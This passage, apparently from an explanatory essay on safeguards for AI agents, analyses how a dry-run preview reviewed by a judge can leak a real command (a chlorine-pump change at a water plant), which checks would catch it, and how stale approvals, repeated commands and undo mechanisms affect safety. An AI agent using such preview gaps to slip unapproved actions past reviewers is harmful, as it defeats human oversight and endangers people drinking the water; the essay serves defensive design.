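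| Calls | Command | What the preview reports | What happens at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Read the flow, tank level and chlorine concentration | 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a normal level, 2 grams per cubic metre | Nothing changes |
| 4–6 | Slow pump B, stop it and close its outlet valve | OK, and the flow falls to 500 | Pump B keeps running and the flow stays at 1,000 |
| 7 | Set the chlorine pump to 1,000 grams an hour | OK | The chlorine pump slows to 1,000 grams an hour |
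| 8–9 | Close two valves for the maintenance crew | OK | Nothing changes |
| 10–12 | Read the flow, tank level and chlorine concentration | 500 cubic metres an hour, a normal level, 2 grams per cubic metre | Nothing changes, and the water now gets 1 gram per cubic metre |

The preview looks perfect. Call 7 would be correct at half the flow, and it does harm only because the earlier calls were simulated. If the judge takes three hours to decide, 3,000 cubic metres of water leave the plant with half the intended chlorine. An alarm at the outlet might sound, but the staff would have no particular reason to connect it with a preview.

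If the judge rejects the plan, the chlorine stays too low until somebody notices. If the judge approves it, the agent stops pump B, the flow falls to 500 and the concentration returns to 2 grams. The approved plan then hides the leak, so a plant could preview many plans this way before anyone found the fault.

Some checks would miss this failure. watlowlib's *Safety* describes a library for controlling industrial heaters, in which any call that changes a setting must include an explicit confirmation or it fails before anything reaches the device. The same rule at the water plant would stop a careless call that left out the confirmation, but a plan written for live execution would already include it.

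| Check | What it does at call 7 |
|---|---|
| The judge reads the preview | Misses the leak, because all 12 calls report success |
| A fixed limit of 500 to 3,000 grams an hour | Misses it, because 1,000 is within the limit |
| A confirmation in the call | Misses it if the plan already includes the confirmation |
| A minimum of 1.5 grams for each cubic metre of measured flow | Refuses the call, because the real flow requires at least 1,500 grams an hour |
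| A preview login that can't change settings | Refuses the call |
| A rule that calls with no simulated version fail | Stops the preview before the call reaches the pump |
| A count of the simulated calls | Finds 11 instead of 12, after the pump has slowed but before the judge decides |

The rule about missing simulations takes the least effort to add, and it also lets the engineers see which tool needs work. But it depends on the preview program correctly identifying what it is simulating. The restricted login is the better safeguard if the program gets this wrong, because the pump's controller enforces it. The minimum tied to the flow also protects the plant outside previews, and it still permits call 7 in live execution, when the flow has actually fallen to 500.

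### When conditions change after the preview

A plan can also do harm after a faultless preview if the world changes before the agent executes it. Suppose the judge at the water plant approves the plan to halve output in the afternoon, and the agent runs it at night, when firefighters are drawing water for a large fire. The plan is now a bad idea because the preview's prediction is out of date. Better isolation would not help, since the preview changed nothing and its result reached the plant through the approval step.

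The risk grows with the delay. If changes that matter arrive at random at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance that the preview is still valid after *t* hours is

> e^(−*rt*).

If one such change happens every ten hours on average, a plan that waits two hours has an 18% chance of being out of date, and a plan that waits eight hours has a 55% chance.

A user can save a Terraform plan and apply it later. As a partial safeguard, Terraform rejects the saved plan if its own record of the system has changed in the meantime, but it may not detect a change that somebody made by hand without updating that record. A plan for physical equipment could include the readings its prediction depends on, and the agent could take them again just before it starts. Even then, something could change between the last reading and the first command.

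Spires describes a related problem with lost replies in *Building for the Model Hardware Standard*. After a delayed or dropped connection, an agent may be unable to tell whether its command took effect, and if it repeats the command, a robot arm could break the object it is handling. The risk depends partly on how the command is worded. "Set the chlorine pump to 1,000 grams an hour" is safe to repeat, but sending "reduce the chlorine by 1,000 grams an hour" twice could leave the water with none.

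Spires works for the internet company Fastly, which has built a prototype that compares each call with the device's declared limits before passing it on. The prototype also restricts how often an agent can send commands, because repeated use wears out equipment even if each command is legitimate. Neither check would necessarily catch the duplicate, since a rate of zero may be a permitted setting.

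### Undoing an agent's actions

If an agent's actions were always reversible, a preview that accidentally changed the live system would matter much less. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway made more deletions reversible. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Those can now be undone for 48 hours too. This helps only if somebody notices the deletion in that time, which might not happen over a long weekend.

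A preview can also make its changes on a copy, so that there is nothing to undo. When a Replit user previews an earlier version of an app, the database company Neon creates a branch of the database as it stood at that moment. The branch shares the existing data, so it is ready almost immediately, and the previewed app reads and writes only there. The branch covers only the database, so if the app also sends emails or charges credit cards, those calls need separate stand-ins.

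Databases offer a more exact kind of preview through transactions. The database carries out a group of changes, reports the results and then cancels the whole group, so other users never see the changes. But until they are cancelled, the changes may lock tables and delay live work. If a change causes another program to send a message, cancelling the transaction also does not recall the message.

Long tasks that involve several companies' systems can't run inside one transaction. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed letting each step take effect at once and pairing it with an action that compensates for it, such as cancelling a hotel booking. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to teams of AI agents, with separate agents to check the results. *Stratus* (Chen and colleagues, 2025)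 describes agents that repair faults in cloud services and can undo an unsuccessful repair before trying again, so a failed attempt should not leave the service worse off.

Compensation is often approximate. Cancelling a booking may incur a fee, and somebody else may take the room before the agent tries to book it again. An apology does not make people forget a false missile alert, and a company can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.

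The order of the calls in a plan can limit the damage. Suppose a plan has 12 calls, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, and one of them emails customers that the work is finished. If the agent sends the email first, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the other 11 calls fails and makes the email false. If the email is the last call, the agent sends it only after all the others have worked.

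This ordering helps in live execution but not when a preview leaks, because a simulated call returns success whether or not the real one would have worked. If the email tool has no simulated version, the preview emails customers about work that nobody has approved. The same limit applies at the water plant, where staff can turn the chlorine back up within seconds but can't treat water that has already reached people's homes.
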